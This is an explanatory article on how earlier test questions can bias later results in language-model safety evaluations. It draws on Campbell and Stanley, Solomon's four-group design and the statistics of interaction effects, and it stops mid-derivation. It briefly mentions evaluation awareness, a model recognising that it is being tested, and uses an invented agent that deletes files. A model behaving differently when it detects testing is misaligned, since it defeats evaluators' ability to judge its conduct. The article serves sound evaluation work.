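# How Earlier Testing Changes Later Test Results, and Whether Those Results Hold in Deployment

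## How an earlier test can change a later result

Measuring people can change them. Someone who takes an intelligence test twice usually scores a little higher the second time, and answering a questionnaire about drinking may lead a person to drink less. Researchers in education, psychology and medicine have studied such effects for about a century. People who evaluate language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have the same problem. They often ask a model dozens of questions and then report the score as if the questions had not changed the model.

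Suppose an evaluator sends a model 20 requests that it ought to refuse, all in one conversation, and the model refuses 12. The evaluator then adds an instruction to decline anything that could help someone cause harm, and sends 20 more requests of equal difficulty. This time the model refuses 17. The refusal rate has risen from 60% to 85%, and the evaluator would like to attribute the increase to the instruction. But the company that runs the chatbot wants to know how the model will respond when a user's very first message is a dangerous request. In that case the model will have the instruction but will not have just answered 20 safety questions, so the 85% may not predict how often it will refuse.

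A *probe* is a question or task that an evaluator gives a system to measure a behaviour. The first twenty of this evaluation's forty probes form the *pretest*, and the last twenty form the *posttest*. The *intervention* is the change whose effect the evaluator wants to measure, here the new instruction. A system's *exposure history* is everything it has processed before a probe that can still affect its answer. At question 21, that includes the twenty earlier questions and the model's answers to them, which remain in the conversation and which the model processes again before each reply.

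An *unexposed control* is a comparison condition that omits the earlier testing but is otherwise identical. Here the evaluator could give the instruction to another copy of the model before any testing, then ask it each posttest question in a new conversation. (In a single conversation, the fifth posttest question would follow four others.) *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes a 200-session experiment with such a control. In half of the design, the full transcript stayed available throughout the session. The other half used the same questions in the same order but put each one in a new conversation.

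An earlier item or answer can influence a later one, an effect called *carryover*. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) ran three openly available models through conversations built from harmful requests and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. On one of their two sets of requests, the models refused 90% of the time just after a refusal and about 33% of the time just after any other reply. Most of that gap probably arose because the researchers had placed similar requests next to each other, and a model that refuses one request tends to refuse a similar one whatever came before. They also tested one model on questions where its answers varied, holding the question fixed and changing only the preceding behaviour. The gap was then about 17 percentage points on the same set and about 5 on the other. So there is some carryover, but its size depends heavily on the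 questions.

The two halves of the test also have to be comparable. *AMEL* (2026) reports a run in which a model judged 21 items in a single conversation, and its rate of "no" answers climbed from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. But the items went from clear "yes" cases to clear "no" cases, so a model with no carryover could have shown much of the same climb.

### Internal and external validity

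Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, supplied the terms that experimenters still use for this problem. *Internal validity* concerns whether the intervention made a difference in this experiment. *External validity* concerns which populations, settings, versions of the intervention and ways of measuring the effect generalises to. They regarded internal validity as the minimum, since nobody can interpret an experiment without it. They thought external validity could never be completely settled, because every generalisation reaches beyond the cases in the sample and relies on a guess about which differences matter. Experimenters don't worry that weighing an iron bar will change it, for example, but they had already seen pretests affect people.

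Both terms are now used in AI evaluation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to match the conditions of practical use as closely as they can. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The guidance deals mainly with capability tests and does not cover tests of how a model is inclined to behave, but a refusal rate needs both kinds of validity just as much.

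Campbell and Stanley listed twelve threats to validity, and the pretest appears among them twice.

### The testing effect and the interaction

They called the first of these threats "testing", meaning that taking one test changes the score on the next. People new to intelligence tests gained as much as three to five IQ points on a second sitting, even though no one had told them their scores or which items they had missed. In a trial of a weight-control therapy, the first weigh-in might itself prompt people to lose weight. A *testing effect* in this sense is a change in later results caused by earlier testing, whether or not there is an intervention. It threatens internal validity because an evaluator can mistake it for the effect of the intervention.

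An evaluator can correct for this with a control group that takes both tests but does not get the intervention. Suppose a second copy of the model answers all forty questions without the new instruction, and its refusal rate rises from 60% to 65%. The evaluator can subtract those 5 points from the first copy's 25-point rise, which leaves 20 points attributable to the instruction.

This subtraction does not remove the other threat, which is that the pretest may change how strongly the intervention works. Campbell and Stanley called this the "interaction of testing and X", where X stands for the intervention. Their example was *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against antisemitism. Some viewers might enjoy the love story and hardly notice the social message, but viewers who had just filled in a 100-item test about antisemitism probably would notice it. The film could then change attitudes only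 in audiences that had taken the test. A control group that took the test but did not see the film would not reveal this, and every group that did see the film had been "warmed up by the pretest", as Campbell and Stanley put it.

The *testing-by-intervention interaction* is the difference between the intervention's effect in systems tested earlier and its effect in systems not tested earlier. Older literature calls it pretest sensitization. An invented example shows why a tested control group is not enough. Suppose the evaluator runs the test so many times that chance does not affect the results, and asks each posttest question in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answers cannot affect one another. The table gives posttest refusal rates in three imaginary worlds.

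| Condition | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest, no instruction | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Pretest, instruction | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| No pretest, no instruction | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| No pretest, instruction | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Effect of instruction after a pretest | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Effect of instruction without a pretest | 20 points | 10 points | 30 points |
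| Interaction | 0 | +10 points | −10 points |

An evaluator who pretests every copy sees only the first two rows, which are the same in all three worlds. Without the instruction, the pretest raises the refusal rate by 5 points in every world. But with the instruction, the refusal rate for a user's first message is 80% in World A, 70% in World B and 90% in World C. In World B the interaction is (85 − 65) − (70 − 60) = 10 points, so half of the instruction's apparent 20-point benefit depends on a pretest that won't happen in deployment. The evaluator needs the two rows without a pretest to tell these worlds apart, and the four-group design that Solomon published in 1949 includes them.

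The usual analysis of a randomised trial assumes that the intervention's effect does not depend on anything that taking part in the research did to people beforehand. *In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) calls this the additivity assumption. Random assignment balances the groups, but it does not make the assumption true, because both groups have been through the same assessment.

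An earlier assessment can reduce or increase the effect of a later intervention. It can reduce the effect by producing some of the change itself, for instance in heavy drinkers who were already thinking of cutting down. It can increase the effect by preparing people for the intervention. In one study, completing a long questionnaire about sexual behaviour affected how receptive adolescents were to a programme and whether they later used condoms. A limit on the scale can also reduce the measured effect, without any psychological cause. If twenty safety questions had already pushed the model's refusal rate to 95%, the instruction could add at most 5 percentage points.

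McCambridge and colleagues say that such interactions undermine internal validity, whereas Campbell and Stanley class them as threats to external validity. Both views are defensible. In World B, the 20 points correctly measure the instruction's effect on a model that has just answered twenty safety questions, which is how Campbell and Stanley would see it. But an evaluator who reports the 20 points as "the effect of the instruction", without mentioning the pretest, is making a wider claim, and the figure is a biased estimate of that wider effect.

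The few published results that Campbell and Stanley could cite showed either no interaction between pretest and treatment or one that weakened the treatment's effect. Solomon found that a pretest made spelling lessons less effective. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) adds that a reaction to measurement does not necessarily bias a trial's result, and that when it does, the bias is often small enough to ignore. There is at least a reason to check for an interaction in language models, because *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that the influence of earlier answers on later ones can differ between models and between system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. If a new system prompt changes how much a model's earlier answers influence its next one, the prompt and the pretest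 interact.

People can also behave differently because they know they are in an experiment, which Campbell and Stanley treat as a further threat to validity. Evaluators of AI models use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model states it.

### Where a language model carries exposure

A language model's exposure to an earlier test can sometimes be removed, whereas a person cannot forget a pretest on request. Whether removal is possible depends on which of four places holds the exposure.

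One way an earlier test can change a later result is by remaining in the conversation sent to the model. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, so earlier questions affect a response only if the developer's software sends them again or attaches a stored conversation. A stored conversation can persist across sessions and jobs, so a carelessly written test script may carry one run into the next.

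The second carrier is stored memory, the information that a product keeps from one conversation and supplies to later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on saved memories and past chats, as well as a user's library files and connected applications such as Gmail. The files and applications belong to the third carrier, the surrounding environment, which is whatever the model can read or has altered outside the conversation.

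The last is the model's trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. NAAIMES warns that if test questions end up in training data, the model may score higher on them than on new questions. Whether they do can depend on the account the evaluator uses, because OpenAI may train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts when a setting allows it, but does not train on data sent through its developer interface without explicit consent.

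A *fresh session* is a run that starts with no earlier conversation and no stored memory. Opening a new chat clears the conversation, but the session is fresh only if memory is also off. Even a fresh session doesn't remove the other two carriers, which are files the model wrote during the pretest and changes that training made to its weights.

A chat labeled new or temporary may still use information from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat creates no memories but can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. Even then, there is an exception for safety summaries. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short notes about earlier conversations that the system may use later in rare, high-risk cases involving suicide, self-harm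 or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separately from ordinary memory, and turning memory off does not disable them. In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult cases, its cross-conversation updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. An evaluator who sends twenty alarming messages from one account should therefore not assume that the next conversation is unaffected by them.

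### Choosing the exposure history

NAAIMES tells evaluators to decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it. Here, that means deciding which exposure history the behaviour should hold under, and only then choosing a control group.

The table rows without a pretest are the relevant ones for a stranger's first message, but first-message scores can also mislead about long conversations. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports that conversations in which users went on to clarify their requests ended at similar levels of harmfulness regardless of how safe the first reply was, and concludes that a firm initial refusal is a poor proxy for safety over the whole conversation. In its statistical model, safer first replies were still associated with safer conversations, so the first reply provides some evidence. Twenty unrelated safety questions would also be a poor substitute for this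 kind of conversation history, since a user who rephrases and explains one request creates a different context.

A system that has already been tested is sometimes the right one to study. Campbell and Stanley made this point about schools, where examinations are routine and results from pretested pupils may carry over to other pupils with little trouble. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, if its operator plans to run the same checks every morning. An evaluator can then include those checks in the trial, as long as they leave the agent with the same memory and files as they will in deployment.

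## Comparing groups with and without the earlier test

The exposure history an evaluator chooses mostly determines which experiment to run. If the system will reach its users untested, a posttest alone is enough. If the operator will run the same checks in deployment, the evaluator needs a pretest and a posttest with a control group. Solomon's four-group design suits an evaluator who needs results for both cases, or who has a result from pretested copies and wants to know whether it holds for untested ones.

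### What each design can measure

The table assumes that the evaluator assigns runs to groups at random and treats the groups identically apart from the pretest and the intervention.

| Design | Groups | Intervention's effect after a pretest | Intervention's effect without a pretest | Testing effect and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest-posttest with a control group | Two, both pretested | Yes | No | No |
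| Posttest only | Two, neither pretested | No | Yes | No |
| Solomon's four groups | Two pretested, two not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the pretest-posttest design, both groups take the pretest, one receives the intervention, and both take the posttest. Anything else that happens between the tests should affect both groups equally, so the difference between the groups reflects the intervention, but only its effect on copies of the model that have taken a pretest. The design also does not isolate the testing effect, which is the pretest's own effect on posttest results. If the control copies refuse more often on the posttest, the cause may be the pretest or a change the provider made to the model between the tests.

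In the posttest-only design, one group receives the intervention, the other does not, and the evaluator tests each group once, afterward. This prevents a pretest from distorting the result, but the evaluator can't learn how a pretest would have changed it.

Campbell and Stanley usually preferred the posttest-only design to the pretest-posttest design and thought that researchers in education and psychology greatly underused it. Their main reason was that random assignment already makes the groups comparable, within limits that the significance test takes into account. Researchers found it hard to give up "knowing for sure" that their groups had started out equal, but almost all agricultural experiments of the time had no pretest. A pretest also sometimes makes no sense, such as when children have not begun the subject being tested, or when jurors in a study of lawyers' briefs would have to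 give a verdict at the start.

Campbell and Stanley saw three uses for pretest scores. The scores account for some of the differences between people, which makes the comparison more precise. They can also show whether the intervention works better for high scorers than for low scorers. And if many people drop out before the posttest, the researcher can use the scores to check whether those who left one group differed from those who left the other. In schools, where testing is routine, Campbell and Stanley thought these advantages might make a pretest the better choice.

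But other measures can provide the extra precision without a pretest. Campbell and Stanley noted that a pupil's average grade might predict the posttest better than a short pretest would. An evaluator of a language model can do even better, without pretesting the copies in the experiment, by giving the posttest questions to a separate copy and using its scores to measure how hard each question is.

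Solomon's design combines the other two. It estimates the intervention's effect with and without a pretest, and it also checks for outside changes. The posttest is the first test for the group that received neither the pretest nor the intervention, so its scores can be compared with the pretest scores of the other groups. If the questions are equally difficult and the scores still differ by more than chance would explain, something else changed between the two dates. If a company hosts the model, that could be an unannounced update.

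The groups must also run under the same conditions, which Solomon's own experiment on spelling lessons did not ensure. Campbell and Stanley objected that when each group has its lesson in a single session, a joke or a fire across the street can affect one group and not the others. An evaluator who runs every pretested copy on Monday and every untested copy on Tuesday makes the same mistake. Campbell and Stanley recommended assigning sessions to conditions at random while balancing factors such as time of day and day of the week.

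### Calculating the interaction

With four groups, the testing-by-intervention interaction is a difference between two differences:

(pretested treated − pretested untreated) − (unpretested treated − unpretested untreated)

In an invented example, an agent manages a company's files, and the intervention is a rule against deleting anything without permission. Each run gives the agent one task in which it could delete files it should keep. The evaluator does 400 independent runs in each group and counts the runs in which the agent deletes those files.

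| Group | Unsafe runs out of 400 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretested, with the rule | 24 | 6% |
| Pretested, without the rule | 72 | 18% |
| Unpretested, with the rule | 56 | 14% |
| Unpretested, without the rule | 80 | 20% |

The rule lowers the rate of unsafe actions from 18% to 6% in pretested agents, a drop of 12 percentage points, and from 20% to 14% in agents without a pretest, a drop of 6 points. The interaction is −12 − (−6) = −6 points, so the rule has only half the benefit in agents without a pretest that the evaluator would measure in pretested ones. The pretest lowers the rate by 2 points in agents without the rule and by 8 points in agents with it, which gives the same interaction.

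All four rates are subject to chance. A rate *p* measured over *n* independent runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances of the four groups add up even though the formula subtracts some of the rates. The standard error of the interaction is therefore

√[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.14 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 400] ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.8 points and a 95% interval from about −12.8 to 0.8. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

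This interval includes zero, so the interaction is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the best single estimate is still −6, and the interval also includes −12, which is as large as the whole effect the evaluator measured after a pretest. The experiment was too small to tell a harmless interaction from a serious one, so the evaluator can't conclude that there was no interaction. If the evaluator made 1,600 runs per group and found the same four rates, the interval would run from about −9.4 to −2.6 and exclude zero.

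To show that an interaction is negligible, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how large an interaction would be harmless, say 3 points in either direction, and then check that the whole interval falls within those bounds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests like this. With that bound, the interval from −12.8 to 0.8 fails because it extends well below −3.

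Another common mistake is to test the two effects separately and compare only whether each is significant. Suppose the evaluator had made only 200 runs per group and found the same rates. The rule's effect would be significant after a pretest (−18.3 to −5.7) but not without one (−13.3 to 1.3), and the evaluator might conclude that the rule works only in pretested agents. The interval for the interaction would be −15.6 to 3.6, which includes zero and so does not support that conclusion. Campbell and Stanley found the same error in pretest-posttest experiments. Researchers tested the treated and control groups' gains separately, found that only the treated group's was significant, and claimed an effect without comparing the groups.

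The result can also depend on the scale. *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*, a randomised trial that used Solomon's design, tested for interactions with linear regression for continuous outcomes and a form of logistic regression, which works with odds, for outcomes in ordered categories. If the evaluator analyses the 400-run example by ordinary logistic regression, the rule multiplies the odds of an unsafe action by 0.29 after a pretest and by 0.65 without one. The ratio of these figures is 0.45, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.82. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no interaction, so the interaction is significant in odds, although the same data give a non-significant one in percentage points. Both calculations are correct, but percentage points are probably more useful to an operator who wants to know how many unsafe actions to expect in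 a thousand runs. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the data.

### The dispute over the analysis

Solomon's design produces six sets of scores, two from pretests and four from posttests, and Campbell and Stanley knew of no single statistical procedure that used all six. They suggested ignoring the pretest scores and analysing the four sets of posttest scores as a two-by-two table, as in the example above. This is simple, but it loses the information in the pretests. *Alternatives in Analyzing the Solomon Four Group Design* (Newman, Benz and Williams, 1990) proposes using the available pretest scores to reduce the error and make the analysis more powerful.

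Braver and Braver had proposed a different solution in 1988, a sequence of tests that stops as soon as one of them is significant. Sawilowsky (1996), in *Controlling Experiment-wise Type I Error of Meta-analysis in the Solomon Four-group Design*, sets out the steps:

1. Test the interaction, using the four posttests. If it is significant, the pretest has altered the intervention's effect, and further tests explore how.
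2. Otherwise, test the intervention's overall effect across the pretested and unpretested groups.
3. If that is not significant, compare the two pretested groups, adjusting for their pretest scores.
4. If that is not significant either, compare the two unpretested groups.
5. If there is still no significant result, combine the comparisons from steps 3 and 4.

The last step uses a method from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies, to combine the two halves of the experiment as if they were two studies of the same intervention. It converts each half's result to a standard score, *z*, and calculates a combined score, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2. If each half gives a *z* of 1.4, neither result is significant alone, but the combined score is 1.98, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Braver and Braver argued that this gave the four-group design adequate power even with no more total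 participants than a posttest-only experiment.

The objection is that every extra step adds another chance of a false positive. Sawilowsky and colleagues (1994), in *Metaanalysis and the Solomon 4-Group Design*, simulated the procedure and found that its overall false positive rate was nearly three times the nominal rate. They also found that traditional tests were more powerful than the meta-analytic approach, as long as researchers did not run them conditionally, one after another. In Sawilowsky's later simulations, with 30 participants per group, normally distributed scores and no real effects, 13.7% of experiments ended in a significant result instead of the intended 5%. Braver and Braver dropped step 2 in a 1995 revision, which lowered the figure only to about 12%.

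In the original sequence, the interaction test accounted for 5.1 of the 13.7 percentage points of false positives. These are false alarms about the pretest, and a researcher who makes one has not yet claimed that the intervention works. The other 8.5 points are false claims about the intervention, still above the intended 5%. The meta-analytic step contributed only 0.02 points in the original sequence and 0.7 in the revised one, so most of the inflation comes from running repeated tests until one is significant. A researcher who planned the combined test in advance and ran only that test would keep the 5% rate.

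Sawilowsky suggested three remedies. Researchers can apply stricter thresholds, such as 2% for each of the four tests in the revised sequence, or treat the pretest as another factor in an ordinary analysis of the posttests. He preferred a third option, which was to avoid the four-group design when neither theory nor evidence suggests an interaction, because reviews had found pretest sensitization to be rare. But those reviews covered research on people and give little guidance about language models. His preferred remedy also doesn't suit researchers who want to find out whether an interaction exists, because it requires them to assume that there isn't one.

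For an AI evaluation, averaging the two halves whenever the interaction is non-significant is a worse problem than the sequence's error rate. In the invented example with 400 runs per group, the interaction in percentage points has a *p*-value of about 0.08, so the evaluator would move on to step 2, find a statistically significant average reduction in unsafe actions of 9 points (95% interval for the change −12.4 to −5.6), and stop there. But the estimated reduction for untested agents is 6 points, so a company deploying untested agents would expect one and a half times the benefit that the relevant groups showed. The HPV vaccine trial checked for pretest sensitization before following Braver and Braver's procedure, so this two-stage method was still in use after it was criticized.

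An evaluator can avoid the dispute by choosing the main comparison in advance. For agents that will reach users untested, that is the comparison between the two groups that didn't take the earlier test, which here shows a difference of −6 points, with an interval from −11.2 to −0.8. The evaluator makes this comparison regardless of the result of the interaction test, and reports the interaction separately with its own interval because it answers a different question.

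### Running one snapshot with and without the pretest

Solomon needed four groups because a person can be in only one of them. An evaluator can often restore a software system to an earlier state using a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the system's state from which several runs can start identically. For a chatbot with no stored memory, the evaluator only has to save the conversation text and keep the model and its settings fixed. An agent's snapshot must also contain its memory and files.

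For each posttest item, the evaluator starts four branches from the snapshot. One gets only the pretest, one only the intervention, one the pretest followed by the intervention, and one neither. The evaluator then gives all four branches that item, records the results and discards the branches. The comparison is paired because every item appears under all four conditions.

Pairing helps because items differ. Some tasks will tempt an agent to delete files under any condition and others never will, so if each group receives its own random selection of tasks, one group may get more of the tempting ones by luck. With the same tasks in every group, that can't happen. The variance of a difference between two results, A and B, is

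Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the last term, the covariance, is positive when the two conditions tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example used 400 different tasks, ran each one once under all four conditions, and found the same four rates. If the results of any two conditions had a correlation of 0.3 across tasks, the interval for the interaction would narrow from between −12.8 and 0.8 to between −11.7 and −0.3. It would then exclude zero, though only just, with no additional runs.

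Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Pairing reduces only the data noise, while averaging several runs of each question reduces the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4. These figures come from comparisons between different models. One model with two exposure histories may well behave more consistently than two models do, but Wang did not test that.

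Repeated runs are also no substitute for more tasks. An evaluator who runs 40 tasks ten times each has 400 runs but only 40 tasks from which to judge how the agent would handle others. Campbell and Stanley described the same problem in schools, where researchers assigned whole classes to a teaching method but analysed the pupils as if they had assigned each one separately. The remedy was to use class averages. Similarly, the evaluator can calculate the interaction separately for each task and base the standard error on how much the 40 values vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows the same principle by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. If the questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the standard error also needs a term for the covariance within each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple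 Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out this term.

The pretest can create the same problem if the evaluator saves compute by running it once and putting every posttest item after the same transcript. All the pretested runs then share one set of earlier answers. If the model happened to refuse almost everything in that transcript, the experiment would measure the effect of those refusals and could miss the effect of a typical pretest. The evaluator should therefore generate many pretest transcripts and spread the items across them. The evaluator can use each transcript in both the branch with the intervention and the branch without it, since the pretest comes first in either case.

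An evaluator who controls the software that picks each word can also give paired runs the same random numbers, usually by setting the same seed. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show that this leaves the expected difference between two models unchanged and reduces the variance whenever the models tend to be right or wrong together under the same random numbers. In their experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. They expect the method to help most when the models are similar, so it may suit two branches of a single model. But they didn't compare exposure histories, and a long pretest may change the probabilities of the next word so much that sharing random numbers helps little.

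### When the pairing fails

This comparison requires all the branches to run on the same system. Evaluators often reach a model through an *endpoint*, an address where their software sends requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the endpoint stays the same. If an update happens after the untested branches have run but before the pretested ones, the evaluator will mistake the update's effect for an effect of the pretest.

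Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to find out how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers and recorded the probabilities that each model gave for the first piece of its reply. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They could not confirm them, because two of the providers they asked did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two said it made changes regularly. The tracking periods add up to about 43 years, so the average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long experiment on one endpoint would have about a 7% chance of running into a change, and a day-long one about 0.2%. But the rate varied widely by provider, from no detected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to more than two a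 year on those of Fireworks.

The best protection is to run all four branches of an item close together, in random order, before moving on to the next item. An update during the experiment will then affect all four conditions about equally, so it will not be mistaken for a testing effect. The result may still be harder to interpret, because it will combine measurements of two models. The evaluator can also check the endpoint for changes throughout the experiment. Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices, and in their tests on small open models it could detect a single step of further training. However, it requires an endpoint that reports probabilities, as only 23% did among those they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers another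 inexpensive check and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

Identical requests to a hosted model can produce different probabilities even when the model has not been updated. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the result depends on which other customers' requests the computer is processing at the same moment, and that successive requests may go to different hardware. Setting the same seed therefore does not guarantee matching runs. To estimate this variation, the evaluator can run the branch with neither pretest nor intervention twice and compare the two sets of results as if one had been pretested. If they differ by more than the calculated margin of error, the evaluator has either underestimated the noise or missed a change in the system. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model.

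Running the branches together would not help if a provider sent different kinds of request to different versions of a model, which Chauvin and colleagues mention as a possibility. A pretested conversation is much longer than an untested one, so the two might consistently reach different versions, and the difference would look exactly like a testing effect. The evaluator can rule this out by downloading a model whose weights are public and running it on hardware that nobody else controls. Using such a model through another company's service is not enough, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes were on hosted copies of these models.

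## When a separate untested group is worth its cost

An evaluator who has tested a safety rule only on pretested copies of a model needs to run two more groups to find out whether the rule works as well without the pretest. Whether those groups are worth running depends on how large an interaction between the pretest and the rule is likely to be, and how many runs it would take to detect it. Almost all the evidence on the size of such interactions comes from experiments with people.

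### How much tests change people

*A Meta-Analysis of Pretest Sensitization Effects in Experimental Design* (Willson and Putnam, 1982) pooled comparisons between people who had taken a pretest and people who had not. Most of the comparisons favoured the pretested group, when only about half should have if pretests had no effect. The share was higher still for cognitive outcomes, such as a test of knowledge.

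These results suggest a testing effect more than an interaction, despite the word "sensitization" in the title. A pretest that makes people more receptive to a treatment should raise scores more in treated groups than in untreated ones, but Willson and Putnam found that whether a group was treated did not predict the size of the pretest's effect. On average, then, a pretested control group would have removed most of the bias. But a pooled analysis can miss interactions that run in opposite directions, because a pretest that strengthens one treatment's effect and weakens another's can show no interaction on average.

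Four-group trials provide more direct evidence, but few exist. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, looked for such trials that measured behaviour outside the laboratory and had at least 20 people per group. They found ten, six of them in schools, and two of the ten followed the same pupils. Only two trials showed any sign of an interaction, each within a subgroup of participants.

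The better analysed of the two is the Norwegian study of condom use mentioned earlier, in which researchers trained teenagers to teach their peers about sex. Among already sexually active pupils who had filled in an 80-item questionnaire beforehand, 70% of those who got the training had used a condom the last time they had sex, compared with 51% of those who didn't. Among those who had not filled it in, the figures were 43% and 52%. Based on the published counts, the training's effect differed by about 28 percentage points between pupils who had filled in the questionnaire and those who hadn't (the interaction), with a 95% interval from about 7 to 49. The true interval is probably wider, because this calculation ignores that pupils were grouped in classes. Pupils also seem to have dropped out at different rates in different groups, and after twelve months the differences between the groups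 were no longer significant.

A trial with Cherokee women in the United States suggests the opposite effect. Home visits about cervical cancer raised reported screening by about 6 points among women who had given an interview first and by 13.5 points among women who had not. McCambridge and colleagues saw a hint of an interaction in these figures, although the trial's own test was not significant. The increase was almost 8 points smaller in the interviewed group, with an interval from about 20 points smaller to 5 points larger. Even with 815 women, the trial could not rule out either no interaction or one larger than the effect of the visits.

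Nearly all the outcomes in the ten trials were self-reported, so a questionnaire may have changed what people said more than what they did. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to establish whether this kind of bias exists.

Many more trials have measured the testing effect alone, by comparing people who were asked about a behaviour with people who were not. Psychologists call this the *question-behaviour effect*. An earlier review of 33 trials estimated it at 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.13. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) added ten trials, bringing the total to about 104,000 people, and the estimate fell to 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09). If half of a population already goes for a health check, an effect of 0.06 means roughly two or three more people in every hundred will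 go.

The effect varied a lot, averaging 0.21 for physical activity and 0.04 for medical screening. The trials also showed signs of publication bias, so studies that found no effect may have been less likely to be published. The six trials with plans registered in advance included more than half of all participants, and their estimate was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). These six trials differed widely, so there may still be an effect in some settings, but they suggest that 0.09 is too high.

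### Whether the effects are small enough to ignore

The case for ignoring these effects is that they are small, possibly zero in the best studies, and mostly cancel out when both groups answer the same questions. French and colleagues take roughly this view of most trials.

But many interventions have small effects too. Miles, Elbourne and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, point out that reviews of complex behaviour-change programmes often report effects of only 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations. An effect of 0.09 from the questionnaire alone would be 30% to 45% as large, and the newer estimate of 0.06 would be 20% to 30% as large.

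A testing effect that is equal in both groups cancels out, so these percentages are not the size of the bias. Suppose an exercise programme has an effect of 0.25 and a questionnaire has an effect of 0.06. If the questionnaire helps only the control group, because the programme already covers everything the questionnaire would have prompted people to think about, the trial's estimate will be 0.19, which understates the benefit by about a quarter. The question-behaviour trials cannot show how often this happens, because they did not test the questions both with and without an intervention.

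The British guidance on this problem came from the MERIT (Measurement Reactions in Trials) study, reported in *Reducing bias in trials from reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021). The team consulted 40 experts on the guidance's scope and held a two-day workshop that produced 14 recommendations, which the UK's Medical Research Council and National Institute for Health Research endorse. Under these recommendations, researchers should consider early on whether measurement could bias the trial, gather more evidence if they are unsure, and reduce the risk by measuring less, using the same measurements in every group and relying on routine records where possible.

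Researchers should also avoid measurements that resemble the intervention. In a trial of a walking programme, for example, giving everyone a pedometer can make the control group walk more. Other warning signs that measurement may affect the results include repeated measurements, short follow-up, self-reported outcomes and immediate feedback on scores.

French and colleagues reserve the four-group design for trials in which several of these signs suggest a major problem. The two less demanding options they describe are to study the effect of measurement in a subset of participants or to run a large, simple trial with no baseline measurement. The evidence behind this advice is mostly indirect, and the full MERIT report describes many of its recommendations as "motherhood statements", meaning that nobody could reasonably recommend the opposite.

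Several of the warning signs also apply to language models. If a model answers twenty safety questions and is then instructed to refuse dangerous requests, the pretest resembles the intervention and the posttest follows almost immediately. The effects found in people are small, but those in models may not be. Simhi and colleagues found a 17-point gap on one set of questions, several times the two or three points that the human average implies, although this gap is carryover rather than an interaction.

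### How many runs an interaction takes

The interaction is harder to measure than the intervention's average effect, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose an evaluator makes *N* independent runs, split equally among the four groups, and the results in each group have standard deviation σ. An average over *k* runs then has variance σ²/*k*.

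The average effect of the intervention compares half of the runs with the other half, so its standard error is

√[σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)] = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction combines four averages, each over only a quarter of the runs, so its standard error is

√[4 × σ²/(*N*/4)] = 4σ/√*N*.

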